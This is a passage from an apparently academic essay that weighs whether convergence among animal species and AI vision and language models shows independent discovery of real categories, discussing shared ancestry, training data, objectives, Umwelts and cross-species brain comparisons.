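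Biologists and philosophers have cited these lizards as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the experiment is invalid for that purpose. The sea separated the populations, but they had all inherited much the same anole way of developing, so nobody can tell from the result whether the habitats would have produced these body types in other animals too.

This objection shows that the lizards are a poor test of Gould's view, not that he was right about them. For stickleback fish, biologists have identified a shared cause. Populations isolated in glacial lakes repeatedly evolved reduced pelvic armour by deactivating the same gene, Pitx1. The evidence for anoles is weaker. *A highly conserved ontogenetic limb allometry and its evolutionary significance* finds that differences in limb proportions between species are well established at hatching, which suggests that their causes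 lie in the embryo, but it describes the developmental basis of those differences as little studied.

*Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis* argues that inherited constraint and selection are a false dichotomy. Development makes some shapes arise often, and the habitat then makes some of those shapes fitter than others. If so, Gouldian repetition and true convergence are better treated as two ends of a range, and it is more useful to ask how much development and selection each contributed.

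A less specific version of the anole pattern has better support. *There's more than one way to climb a tree* notes that relatively short limbs also go with narrow perches in *Tropidurus* and *Draco*, two other groups of lizards. This is probably because limb length affects speed and balance differently on a thin branch. Finding the link in these groups makes it harder to attribute to something peculiar to anoles, though all of these animals still inherited a lizard's body.

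### Eyes and the gene Pax-6

Image-forming eyes are a much better example. Camera-type eyes, which focus light through a lens onto a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, in molluscs, in the group that includes jellyfish and even in single-celled organisms. The resemblance is specific, and it has wide scope because light is common and the laws of optics are the same everywhere.

Gould thought that deep homology undermined the claim that eyes evolved independently. Deep homology means that separately evolved traits use genes or cell types inherited from a distant common ancestor. Vertebrates and insects both rely on a gene called Pax-6 to start eye development, and the common ancestor of most living animals probably already had Pax-6 and the two main types of light-sensitive cell.

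Powell and Mariscal disagree, arguing that the ancestor probably had no complex eye and that Pax-6 is not responsible for the features that make one camera eye resemble another. Activating Pax-6 in the wrong part of an animal's body can make an eye grow there, but the gene only triggers the long series of steps that build the eye. Similarly, having the same make of light switch does not explain why two houses have similar lamps. Pax-6 also operates in both vertebrates with camera eyes and insects with compound eyes, so it can hardly determine the eye's layout.

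A shared gene weakens the evidence only if it makes the feature being compared more likely. Nearly every pair of animals shares some developmental genes, so without this restriction almost no two animals would count as independent. Biologists can apply it by disabling a gene and seeing which features change. Powell and Mariscal admit that applying it is not always straightforward, because researchers also have to decide what counts as the same developmental cause.

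Bats and toothed whales show why the restriction needs care. Both groups evolved echolocation, and both inherited the gene for prestin, a protein essential for high-frequency hearing in mammals. Some of the same changes to prestin then occurred separately in the two groups (Allard and Kumar, *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*). The inherited gene gave both groups the same starting point, but the changes may match because physics and chemistry allow very few versions of the protein to work at such high frequencies. By contrast, many high-altitude birds evolved similar improvements in oxygen transport through mostly different changes to their haemoglobin.

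Matching changes can also be accidental. Allard and Kumar recount that a search of whole genomes found signs of convergence between echolocating mammals at more than 200 places. Later work found similar levels of convergence when it grouped echolocating bats with animals that do not echolocate, such as cows, so the 200 matches are weak evidence of a link to echolocation.

Eyes only partly pass this test. If light-sensitive cells arose only once, and by luck, then complex eyes are likely only where such cells already exist. Most of the roughly 70 lineages with eyespots (simple light-sensitive patches) never evolved a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal consider these failures irrelevant to Gould's claim that many important outcomes would not recur at all in thousands of histories. The failures matter more for the argument from convergence, because anyone who counts the systems that share a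 category should also count those that had the opportunity to form it and did not.

### Evolutionary distance as a stand-in for independence

Biologists often don't know in detail how a trait develops, so they use evolutionary distance to estimate independence. This is sensible on average. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* (Conte, Arnegard and colleagues, 2012) estimated how often separate populations used the same genes when they evolved similar traits. The probability fell from about 0.8 for populations with recent common ancestors to between 0.1 and 0.4 for those with the oldest common ancestors in the data.

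Even the lower figures are far from zero, and they are averages. Animals whose lineages split hundreds of millions of years ago can still share a gene, as Pax-6 shows. *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* lists influences besides time, including interbreeding, genetic variation that populations already carry, and the number and arrangement of genes behind a trait. Knowing how distantly two lineages are related is therefore not enough to determine which inherited parts produced their resemblance.

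Distance may also matter less for some kinds of trait than for others. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, surveyed ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. Reports were rarer among more distantly related animals. If history made no difference, they should be more common, since there are many more pairs of distant relatives than of close ones. Ord and Summers conclude that Gould was generally right over long periods.

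The decline was steep for body form but weaker for behaviour and physiology. That is mildly encouraging for realists about categories, because sorting things into kinds is a behaviour. But two animals can behave alike through different internal processes, so similar behaviour doesn't show that their representations are similar. Ord and Summers also assume that the published reports are a fair sample of nature. If biologists prefer to compare close relatives, that preference would produce some of the same decline.

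### Four ways in which AI models share an origin

AI models have no ancestors in the biological sense, but they can share an origin in at least four ways.

The most obvious way models can share an origin is by learning from the same documents or images, as with the photographer's album in section two. Besides the language models already mentioned, Shang and colleagues list Gemma, Mistral and OLMo as drawing on Common Crawl and similar collections. Many image models also learn from overlapping sets of captioned pictures from the web.

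Two models can also share human selection and labelling without sharing any training data. If two companies ask different workers to sort different photographs into the same list of categories, models trained on the results both learn those categories. Shang and colleagues argue that human labels cannot explain the convergence they find, since their models learned in many different ways. Some of the models did learn without labels, but ImageNet, a standard image collection, consists of photographs that people gathered under nouns. A model trained on it without the nouns still learns from the photographs people chose for them.

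The test can also introduce human categories. On Shang and colleagues' measure of direction, two models score 1 if their directions are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs of image models averaged 0.45 on single photographs and 0.73 on concepts, each of which was the average of the items under one ImageNet heading. Shang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that models share concepts and that single pictures are noisier mixtures of them. The increase may also arise partly because people decided which pictures belonged together and averaging removed the peculiarities of each one.

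Architectures and training objectives are another shared origin. All 44 models in the comparison are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Shang and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones that had random weights, and found directional agreement near zero in the untrained ones. The architecture alone therefore does not impose the agreement before training. It could still lead every network to learn in the same way, because such a tendency would have no effect until training began. Inherited development raises the same difficulty in lizards, since an inherited tendency to grow long or short legs can't be seen by comparing eggs.

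The same study offers some evidence that the objective matters. Models trained with CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, or DINO, which learns from pictures alone, had representations more similar to those of other models than models trained with MAE, which fills in missing parts of pictures. When the objective was the same, the choice of dataset made little difference. This is evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, though different datasets of web photographs may still have much in common.

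Finally, some models learn from the outputs of other models. A company may train a small model to imitate a large one, or collect training data from web pages that a language model wrote. In one case, Shang and colleagues raised a model's directional agreement with its teacher from 0.48 to 0.74 by training it to copy the teacher's pattern of similarities. A student model's agreement with its teacher is not independent evidence of convergence, but outsiders often cannot tell which models learned from another model.

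These four origins can operate together, and each can limit what the agreement proves without explaining all of it. In the earlier odds calculation, if there is a 10% chance that a shared origin would have produced a particular agreement anyway, that agreement can multiply the odds by at most 10, whether a researcher compares five models or all 44.

### What convergence researchers concede

Researchers who defend convergence acknowledge much of this. Huh and colleagues concede that developers often aim for human-like systems. They also mention the "hardware lottery", the idea that an AI method may succeed because it suits the available computer chips. If so, some designs became standard for reasons unrelated to how well they represent the world, and models may resemble one another because their designs run quickly on those chips.

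In an appendix on training independence, Shang and colleagues call complete independence of training data "unattainable" for today's large models. By "independently trained", they mean that models differ in architecture, objective, training procedure and data preparation, although the underlying data may still overlap. This usage is common in the field, but the argument from convergence requires a much stronger form of independence.

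They give three reasons to think that shared data do not explain everything:

- Image models and language models agree to some extent, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.
- Models trained on quite different collections still agree. A large CLIP model trained on captioned web pictures and a smaller MAE model trained on ImageNet score 0.38.
- Untrained models show almost no agreement.

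The comparison between CLIP and MAE is the most useful evidence here against the claim that models simply memorise the same files. Their score of 0.38 is not far below the average of 0.45 for pairs of image models. But people took and chose the photographs in both collections, so the collections differ much more in their files than in how people selected them. Agreement between images and text has a similar problem, because people wrote the text, and the score is lower, at 0.31. The untrained models are evidence only about architecture. Shang and colleagues say that separating shared data from shared world structure remains an open question.

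### Sources that the world has shaped

Those who think the world's structure explains convergence can reply that a shared origin doesn't count against their view, because inheritance and training data are how the systems acquire that structure.

The source may well be reliable, but as the first section explained, it counts only once, however many copies it has. The independent evidence is whatever each descendant added through its own contact with the world, and someone has to show how much that was.

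A source also reflects the purposes for which it arose. Natural selection favoured ancestors that left more offspring, and an animal that treats every snake as deadly may leave more offspring than one that stops to tell them apart. Writers and photographers also choose what to record for their own purposes. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and they write far more about celebrities than about soil bacteria. Photographers take more pictures of weddings than of car parks. A model that learns these frequencies accurately has learned what people choose to record, which may be a poor guide to bananas or bacteria.

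A category's survival in several lineages is better evidence than copying alone only if the lineages could have lost it. Powell and Mariscal regard the conservation of Pax-6 as a historical accident, since nothing about its function requires that particular gene. Animals kept it because selection can rarely modify genes that act so early in development. A standard list of image categories can persist for a similar reason. Once hundreds of research groups have built their tests around it, they have good reasons to keep it even if it divides the world badly.

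On the other hand, a single origin doesn't show that something is an accident. Rhodopsin, the pigment in light-sensitive cells, can respond to single photons. Powell and Mariscal suggest that such strong physical demands might have led other histories of life to a similar solution, even if photoreception arose only once in ours. The case that rhodopsin isn't an accident then rests on how well it does a job defined by physics, and the number of descendants that inherited it adds very little. Likewise, a defender of a shared category would make a more convincing case by testing it against measurements that its source never used than by listing the animals or models that have it.

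### Where ancestry and training data differ

Shared training data could explain agreement between models more completely than shared genes explain agreement between animals. Genes help to build an animal's body and brain, but the animal then has its own experiences and doesn't inherit its ancestors' observations. A training set, like a library that many pupils read, contains the examples themselves, so it can supply a category directly. In this respect, a model's architecture is more like inherited brain circuitry than its training data are.

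Biologists can also use family trees to estimate how much two species should resemble each other through descent alone, because animal lineages mostly split and stay apart. AI researchers lack such an estimate, because models mix many sources in different proportions and a new model can draw on the outputs of several older ones. Bacteria are more comparable to AI models because they pass genes between unrelated lineages. Powell and Mariscal concentrate on other organisms partly because this exchange makes convergence in bacteria hard to assess.

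Two animal lineages usually have more opportunity to diverge the longer they are separated, but successive AI models may become more closely related over time if their developers collect ever larger shares of the same web and more of that web comes from earlier models. A recent model from a new company is therefore not necessarily an independent case.

Nobody can rerun the evolution of eyes without Pax-6 in the common ancestor, but AI researchers can retrain a model without Wikipedia, with a different objective, or on pictures that no person chose. Retraining is expensive, though, and companies rarely publish a full list of the data used to train their largest models.

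## The case that overlapping senses, tasks and environments explain convergence

Systems may also represent things alike because they face similar demands. Two animals that hunt the same prey in the same light have reason to notice the same things, whether or not they are related. The same may be true of two networks that must solve the same task.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) coined the term Umwelt for the separate world that he believed every living creature inhabits. He meant a private world of subjective experience, as Feiten explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (2022). *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for whatever a system, including an AI model, can sense and act on.

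Bosch and colleagues hypothesize that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective. They call all of these factors ecological constraints. Systems should represent things similarly where their constraints overlap and differ systematically where they do not. For example, two people may both distinguish faces from other objects but tell individual faces apart differently, and a fly's representations may have even less in common with either person's.

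Constraints can also conflict, so there may be no single representation that is best for every purpose. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but it takes energy and time. Bosch and colleagues note that processing the whole visual field as sharply as its centre would require a brain about ten times larger. An animal that needs to notice the rough shape of a predator rushing towards it may be better off without the detail.

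### Differences as adaptations

Bosch and colleagues mainly oppose universality, the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. Their leading example of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A related idea is the "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. On this view, good representations resemble one another and each bad one goes wrong in its own way, so differences between systems are errors or noise.

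But many differences between animals are regular and useful. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people cannot see, and they don't see red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light-sensitive cell, compared with three in humans. It would be odd to say that either animal's representation falls short of a human's.

A realist can accept these examples, because a bee and a person may perceive different parts of the same flower. Realism has more trouble with systems that perceive the same features but group them differently. Quine's animal could treat a red circle as more like a red square or more like a blue circle. Grouping by colour works better if colour indicates which fruit is ripe, and grouping by shape works better if shape indicates which fruit is edible. Both groupings correspond to something real, but the better one depends on what the animal needs.

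Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal. They would attribute such a case to overlap between Umwelts rather than to a general tendency towards a best model of the world.

Bosch and colleagues' view also differs from an explanation based on inheritance alone, because it allows unrelated systems to converge when they face the same demands. They cite photoreceptors, which they say evolved several times. Camera eyes are a better example, because light-sensitive cells probably share a common ancestor. They also cite a finding that patterns of brain connectivity reflect the evolutionary hierarchy of species. This shows that differences between species are orderly, but inheritance would produce the same pattern.

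### One human-centred cluster

Biologists can often tell whether a similarity comes from similar demands or shared ancestry, as with the flippers of dolphins and ichthyosaurs. This is harder with AI models, because their architecture and training data are both a shared origin and part of their Umwelt. The two explanations make the most clearly different predictions about models that have separate data and designs but face the same demands. If demands drive convergence, these models should have similar representations, which the shared-origin explanation gives no reason to expect.

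According to Bosch and colleagues, AI models agree with one another and with human brains because they share a human-centred Umwelt. People took the training pictures, mostly of places where people live, and named the categories. People even adjusted the objectives that use no labels to suit tasks they care about. Common architectures also have features inspired by human brains, such as a hierarchy of layers. Researchers may therefore have mistaken one cluster of similar systems for a universal pattern.

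Huh and colleagues partly agree. They write that networks may resemble brains because both face similar task and data constraints, and that people train networks on tasks that evolution also shaped human vision to perform, such as recognising whole images. But they think brains and machines share the fundamental problem of extracting the structure of the world, whereas Bosch and colleagues think the problem is the same only because people chose it.

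They propose to find where the cluster ends by studying models whose data, objectives and architectures differ much more from the usual ones, such as those trained on satellite or cell images. If current models align with humans but not with other species, their agreement is not universal.

### Changing the objective

Several experiments have changed what a network has to do while keeping other things nearly fixed. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) compared eight kinds of network with the same architecture. All of them learned from what a simulated rodent saw as it jumped over gaps, searched a maze and did two other tasks.

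One network learned to control the rodent's body to earn rewards (reinforcement learning). Four kinds learned from correct answers to questions such as which task the rodent was doing (supervised learning). Three kinds learned without labels, for example by reconstructing the pictures.

Lindsay and colleagues then compared the networks' similarity structures on 2,048 test pictures. Many of the similarities between networks were close to 1 in the earliest layer they examined, but many were near 0 in the last layer. The reinforcement-learning network differed most from the others on average. Its best matches included networks that had learned to identify the rodent's current task, which the reinforcement-learning network also had to do to act well.

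This is good evidence that objectives matter, with two reservations. Lindsay and colleagues used only one reinforcement-learning network but three copies of each other kind, so some of its peculiarities may be due to chance. Untrained networks were also fairly similar to the trained ones, particularly in the earlier layers, which suggests that the architecture produced part of the agreement. Shang and colleagues found almost no agreement in their untrained transformers, but they used a different measure and a different type of network.

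Learning to act did not generally make networks more brain-like. One layer of the reinforcement-learning network gave the best average match to mouse visual cortex. But Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, found that networks trained to play a 3D game predicted responses about as well as supervised networks in early visual areas, but less well in higher ones.

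Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures in which shape, colour and texture varied separately, and trained each network to classify them by one of the three. Training made that feature easier to read from the network's activity and usually made the others harder to read. Networks trained on different features resembled an untrained network more than they resembled each other.

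In another experiment, shape and colour predicted the correct answer equally well, and the networks favoured colour. Colour was the easiest feature to read from the untrained networks. So networks can agree because their architecture makes one feature easy to extract, even when another feature would work just as well.

Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran a more recent controlled test in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They took a trained network's responses to a large set of photographs and found the directions along which the responses varied most. They split the photographs in half along each of the first three directions, which gave eight broad groups, then trained new networks from scratch to sort the photographs into these groups.

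The networks trained on these coarse groups were at least as similar to high-level visual cortex in humans and macaques as networks trained on 1,000 categories were. They also agreed with human judgments of similarity better than any other model in the comparison. When Mehta and Bonner instead based the groups on raw pixels, which mostly capture features like brightness and contrast, the networks resembled visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The photographs, architecture and training procedure were the same, so the choice of groups must account for the difference.

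In the main experiments, though, the successful groups came from networks that had learned from human labels or captions, so the new networks may have inherited human categories from them. Groups from a network trained without labels gave similar results, which makes human labels a less likely explanation, but the use of photographs taken by people could still explain the results.

### Comparing many existing models

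Isolating the effect of an objective is harder when comparing models that different companies and laboratories have already trained. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied 64 vision models on 23 collections of images. They calculated CKA for each pair of models on two collections at a time, then correlated the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 would mean that relative similarity between pairs was perfectly consistent across the two collections.

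The average correlation was 0.756. Models trained on images without labels were the most consistent, and models trained on labelled categories were the least consistent. Architecture and size mattered less than the type of training. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that learning labelled categories makes a model's representation too specific to those categories.

Models trained on images and text were the most similar to one another, but their relative similarities were less consistent than those of models trained without labels. No other models in the study had training sets as large, so Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data.

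Ciernik and colleagues also found that many pairs of models performed well on ImageNet despite having quite different representations, while on narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers, successful models tended to have similar ones. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. Perhaps a varied dataset offers more than one good way to solve the task.

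A larger study gave less support to the idea that objectives explain convergence. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how 162 models represented 22,248 photographs of objects. It broke down each model's similarity structure into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals or food, and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. No single factor, whether architecture, objective or training data, explained which models had the most widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues suggest that these dimensions may reflect the visual world itself.

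However, in one of their comparisons, which covered 23 networks with the same architecture and training pictures, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in how widely shared the networks' dimensions were. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional image processing had the least. Some of the other comparisons were too small to rule out an effect. For example, two families of label-free objectives differed by a large margin, but with only ten models the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

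Mahner and colleagues' measure of universality also depends on which models are in the comparison. When additional training brought nine models closer to human judgments of similarity, eight of them gained more widely shared dimensions. Humans and models may have picked up the same structure in the world, but the result would also be expected if the 162 models were clustered around humans, because a model that became more human-like would move towards the middle of the cluster. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks that people find useful.

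### Measuring the overlap in advance

The Umwelt hypothesis can fit any pattern of agreement unless researchers choose a measure of overlap beforehand, because any two systems share some constraints and differ in others. For example, if bats and dolphins represent an object alike, one can attribute this to echolocation, which both use, and if they represent it differently, to the fact that bats live in air and dolphins in water.

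*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens, 2024) illustrates the problem. It simulated agents whose only goal was to survive by finding food in a 3D environment. The agents needed more complex vision when the food was more varied and visually complex, as one would expect from the hypothesis. But agents with different architectures learned distinct representations despite sharing this goal. Bosch and colleagues can attribute the difference to architecture, which is on their list of constraints. If the representations had been the same, they could have attributed that to the shared goal and environment.

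To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to list the constraints, decide how much each one counts, and predict how similar particular systems will be before comparing them. Some experiments do part of this by setting a constraint in advance. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitated the development of human vision. These networks grouped pictures by abstract shape, as expected if a human-like constraint produces human-like representations, while ordinary networks grouped them mainly by the surrounding scene. Li, Vu and colleagues have also varied how much the tasks of different models overlap. Such experiments can show that a constraint matters, but they don't yet provide a common scale for comparing a bat with a dolphin or a language model with a person.

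### Whether more capacity would remove the differences

Universalists can reply that today's systems differ because their capacity and data are limited, and that they might all converge given enough of both. Bosch and colleagues doubt this because other constraints would remain. They argue that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not have human representations.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models were more alike, but Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's size or accuracy and how widely other models shared its dimensions. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks' alignment with primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases declined, as their accuracy has reached or passed human levels. This counts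 against the view that brains and networks converge on the same representation, but networks could still be converging with one another on a solution that primates don't use.

Bosch and colleagues also consider a model so large that it contains every Umwelt. They predict that it would need some way to select the information relevant to a particular system, so only parts of it would be good models of a bee or a person. A universalist could accept this and still claim success if the parts fit together into one consistent account of the world, because the bee's and the person's representations would then be partial views of the same thing. Bosch and colleagues consider such scenarios unhelpful for explaining the differences we observe between species, but whether the parts would fit together matters to anyone who wants to infer the world's structure from convergence.

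## Whether animal species arrived at shared categories independently

Distantly related species provide the best test of whether animals arrived at a category independently. Allard and Kumar give one reason from genetics. Close relatives share so many traits and so much DNA that it is hard to tell which DNA goes with which trait. When two distant species have separately acquired the same trait, there are far fewer candidates for the DNA that goes with it.

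Even a distant ancestor can pass on a category, the brain region that forms it, or only the cell types from which each descendant species evolves its own region. The case for independence fails if the species inherited the category, but it may hardly be weakened if they inherited only the cell types.

### Object categories in humans and macaques

The human and macaque lineages split roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed both species the same 92 pictures, each of a single object such as a face, a body part or an eggplant.

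Two monkeys saw each picture for about a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from their inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region that responds to whole objects. The electrodes recorded one neuron at a time, 674 in total. Four people saw the same pictures during fMRI, a brain scan that tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues then compared the two similarity structures. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of pictures, they calculated how much the pattern of activity for one picture differed from the pattern for the other, once in the monkeys and once in the people. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.49. This is substantial given that one method counts the firing of single cells, the other measures blood oxygenation, and noise in either would lower the correlation.

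In both species, the main division was between animate and inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate ones. A clustering program found these groups without labels. Agreement within narrower sets of pictures varied considerably.

| Pictures compared | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All 92 | 0.49 |
| Animate objects | 0.51 |
| Humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
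| Inanimate objects | 0.20 |
| Animal faces | 0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| Human faces | −0.05 (not statistically significant) |

Simple visual resemblance does not seem to explain the broad groups. In human IT cortex, responses to an animate and an inanimate picture were on average 36 percentile points more dissimilar than responses to two animate or two inanimate pictures. In early visual cortex, which processes the image first, the difference was at most 7 points. Models based on simple features such as colour and outline did not reproduce the groups either.

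The similarity between human and macaque categories is weak evidence that the two species arrived at them independently. Their common ancestor was a primate, and earlier brain-imaging research had found corresponding object-sensitive regions in both species. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest that primates may share "a common code" for objects, which they could have inherited from one ancestor. The macaque data therefore add little to the human data as evidence that the division between animate and inanimate things reflects something real, though it may well do so.

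The choice of pictures also matters, because a set with a dozen human faces and a dozen animal faces was likely to reveal a group for faces if the brain had one. Laboratory monkeys also see people every day, so they share some experience with humans.

Human IT cortex distinguished between human faces more strongly than monkey IT cortex did. Monkey IT cortex distinguished more strongly between the faces of monkeys and apes, but that difference was not statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if each species mainly needs to recognise its own members. Bosch and colleagues note that people also represent familiar and unfamiliar faces differently, so experience might explain some of the difference between species. Each group of faces had only 12 pictures, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat the result as a lead for future research.

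Matching brain activity doesn't guarantee matching categories in thought or behaviour either. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that people tended to judge objects as similar if they produced similar activity in human IT cortex, but that people also drew distinctions that the IT representation did not reflect. A macaque could therefore share much of a person's IT representation without sharing all the distinctions that a person makes.

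### The same map in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond best to edges at a particular angle. In cats, ferrets, tree shrews and primates, neighbouring neurons mostly prefer similar angles, and neurons preferring all the different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. Rodents and rabbits also have neurons that prefer particular angles, but these are mixed together in a layout called salt-and-pepper.

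Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, compared maps from ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates. These lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet their maps followed a common design. One measure of this design is pinwheel density, the average number of pinwheel centres in a square whose sides equal the distance between neighbouring areas that prefer the same angle. Because the square scales with the map, large and small brains can be compared.

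Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, reanalysed the data and added cats.

| Species | Pinwheel density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Tree shrew | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
| Cat | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |

All four densities are statistically indistinguishable from π, or about 3.14. A model by Kaschube and colleagues predicts this value. In it, the cortex organises itself as neurons adjust their preferred angles in response to one another, and distant neurons tend to suppress each other's activity. Ferrets raised in the dark had a density of 3.30, so the approximate layout doesn't depend on seeing the world, though their interval of 3.16 to 3.42 just excludes π.

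Schottdorf and colleagues checked whether a simpler process would give the same result. In their rival model, each V1 neuron takes its preferred angle from whichever nearby retinal cells happen to connect to it. If those cells form a perfect hexagonal grid, the model gives a density of about 3.46, which doesn't match the animals. More realistic arrangements didn't match either, so not just any wiring would produce the common design.

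### Whether the ancestor already had the map

Schottdorf and colleagues think the common design probably evolved more than once, because the last common ancestor was a small, shrew-like mammal that they consider unlikely to have had such a map, and because the living species detect angles with different circuits. In cats, the layer of V1 that receives input from the eyes contains neurons that respond most strongly to particular angles. Tree shrews lack such neurons in that layer and detect angles at a later stage.

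The second reason is suggestive, but a lineage could have inherited the map and later changed the circuit behind it. The first reason depends on what the shrew-like ancestor's brain was like, and evidence from a wallaby has made that harder to settle.

Marsupials and placental mammals split about 160 million years ago. Jung, Almasi and colleagues imaged V1 in tammar wallabies, small relatives of the kangaroo, and found orientation pinwheels (*Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, 2022). They suggest that the common ancestor of marsupials and placentals may have had the genes for pinwheels, and that the group containing rodents and rabbits later lost or switched off some of those genes.

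Inheritance from a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than independent origins. If the ancestor had pinwheels, one loss explains the pattern. If it did not, then marsupials, the group containing cats and ferrets, and the group containing primates and tree shrews each had to gain them. Suppose that gains and losses each have a 20% chance of occurring in any one of the four groups (these three and the one without pinwheels), and treat the groups as separate branches. The observed pattern then has a probability of 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 0.10, if the ancestor had pinwheels, and 0.2³ × 0.8, or 0.0064, if it lacked them. Under these assumptions, the pattern is 16 times as likely if the ancestor had pinwheels.

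But the self-organisation model suggests that gains are easy. With a 50% chance of gaining pinwheels and a 5% chance of losing them, the probabilities become 0.043 and 0.063, which slightly favours separate origins. The family tree therefore can't settle the dispute without an estimate of how readily brains develop pinwheels, which is itself a large part of the dispute.

The wallabies' pinwheels also fit the common design imperfectly. Jung and colleagues report densities from 1.95 to 2.97 in six animals, all below π, with an average of about 2.6. The pinwheels were more uneven than in carnivores and primates, and most of the map represented angles close to horizontal or vertical. Perhaps the ancestor passed on a capacity for pinwheels, and only some placental lineages arrived at the precise layout. Living marsupials are also not preserved ancestors. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences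 in cortical cell type organization* makes this point about opossums, which often stand in for early mammals but have evolved separately for as long as we have.

Schmidt and Wolf (2021) argue in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits* that salt-and-pepper may be the older layout. They compare two species to separate the effect of brain size from that of ancestry. The agouti, a large rodent that is active by day, has no pinwheels in its V1 of 320 square millimetres, while the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, has them in a V1 of 48 square millimetres. Whether an animal belongs to the rodent and rabbit group predicts its layout, but the size of its V1 and the number of neurons in it do not.

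As Ibbotson and Jung proposed in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (2020), the concentration of cells at the centre of the retina also predicts the layout fairly well, which would fit an explanation from visual needs. But Schmidt and Wolf point out that retinal design varies with ancestry too, since rodents and rabbits tend to have a horizontal streak of densely packed cells instead of a dense centre. Needs and ancestry mostly vary together in these animals, so a correlation with either one is hard to interpret.

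There are also signs that rodents can still organise neurons by preference. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons in mouse V1 cluster according to which eye they respond to, though not by preferred angle. Others have reported maps of preferred angle in the mouse's superior colliculus, a visual area outside the cortex. *Emergent Orientation Maps* uses a single self-organising network with measurements from rodents, cats or primates to investigate how both layouts arise. If small changes in the measured properties can switch a brain from one layout to the other, pinwheels may have evolved and been lost several times.

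Fred Wolf co-wrote the 2010 paper, the 2015 reanalysis and the 2021 review. The three papers share data and a favoured model, so they are not separate assessments.

### What an orientation map says about categories

Pinwheels are weak evidence about shared categories, whichever explanation of their origin is right, because a map shows where neurons are, not which inputs produce similar responses. If every neuron in a cat's V1 swapped places with another but kept its connections, the pinwheels would disappear. Each picture would still produce the same set of responses in a different order, so the nearest-neighbour score and CKA would not change.

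The precise density is not obviously evidence about the outside world either. If self-organisation produces a value of π, that value comes from how neurons interact. Two brains could have the same density because the same process formed both, just as surface tension makes soap bubbles round.

The edge-detecting neurons themselves are more relevant. Schmidt and Wolf note that most vertebrate visual systems have them, including those of fish, reptiles and birds, as well as mammals with and without pinwheels. One explanation is the structure of images, since such neurons emerge in a model that has to represent a picture with only a few active cells at a time while preserving its statistical patterns. In Jung and colleagues' recordings, about 70% of wallaby V1 neurons responded most strongly to a particular angle, and the mix of neuron types was close to that in cats.

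That is a fairly good argument that edges matter to an animal with eyes. It depends on the model as much as on the number of species, because the vertebrates' common ancestor may already have had such neurons. Edges are also very different from categories such as "food" or "face".

### Number in crows and monkeys

Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 320 million years ago, and they provide one of the best cases for an abstract category evolving separately. The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and colleagues have studied how neurons in both groups respond to the number of items in a picture.

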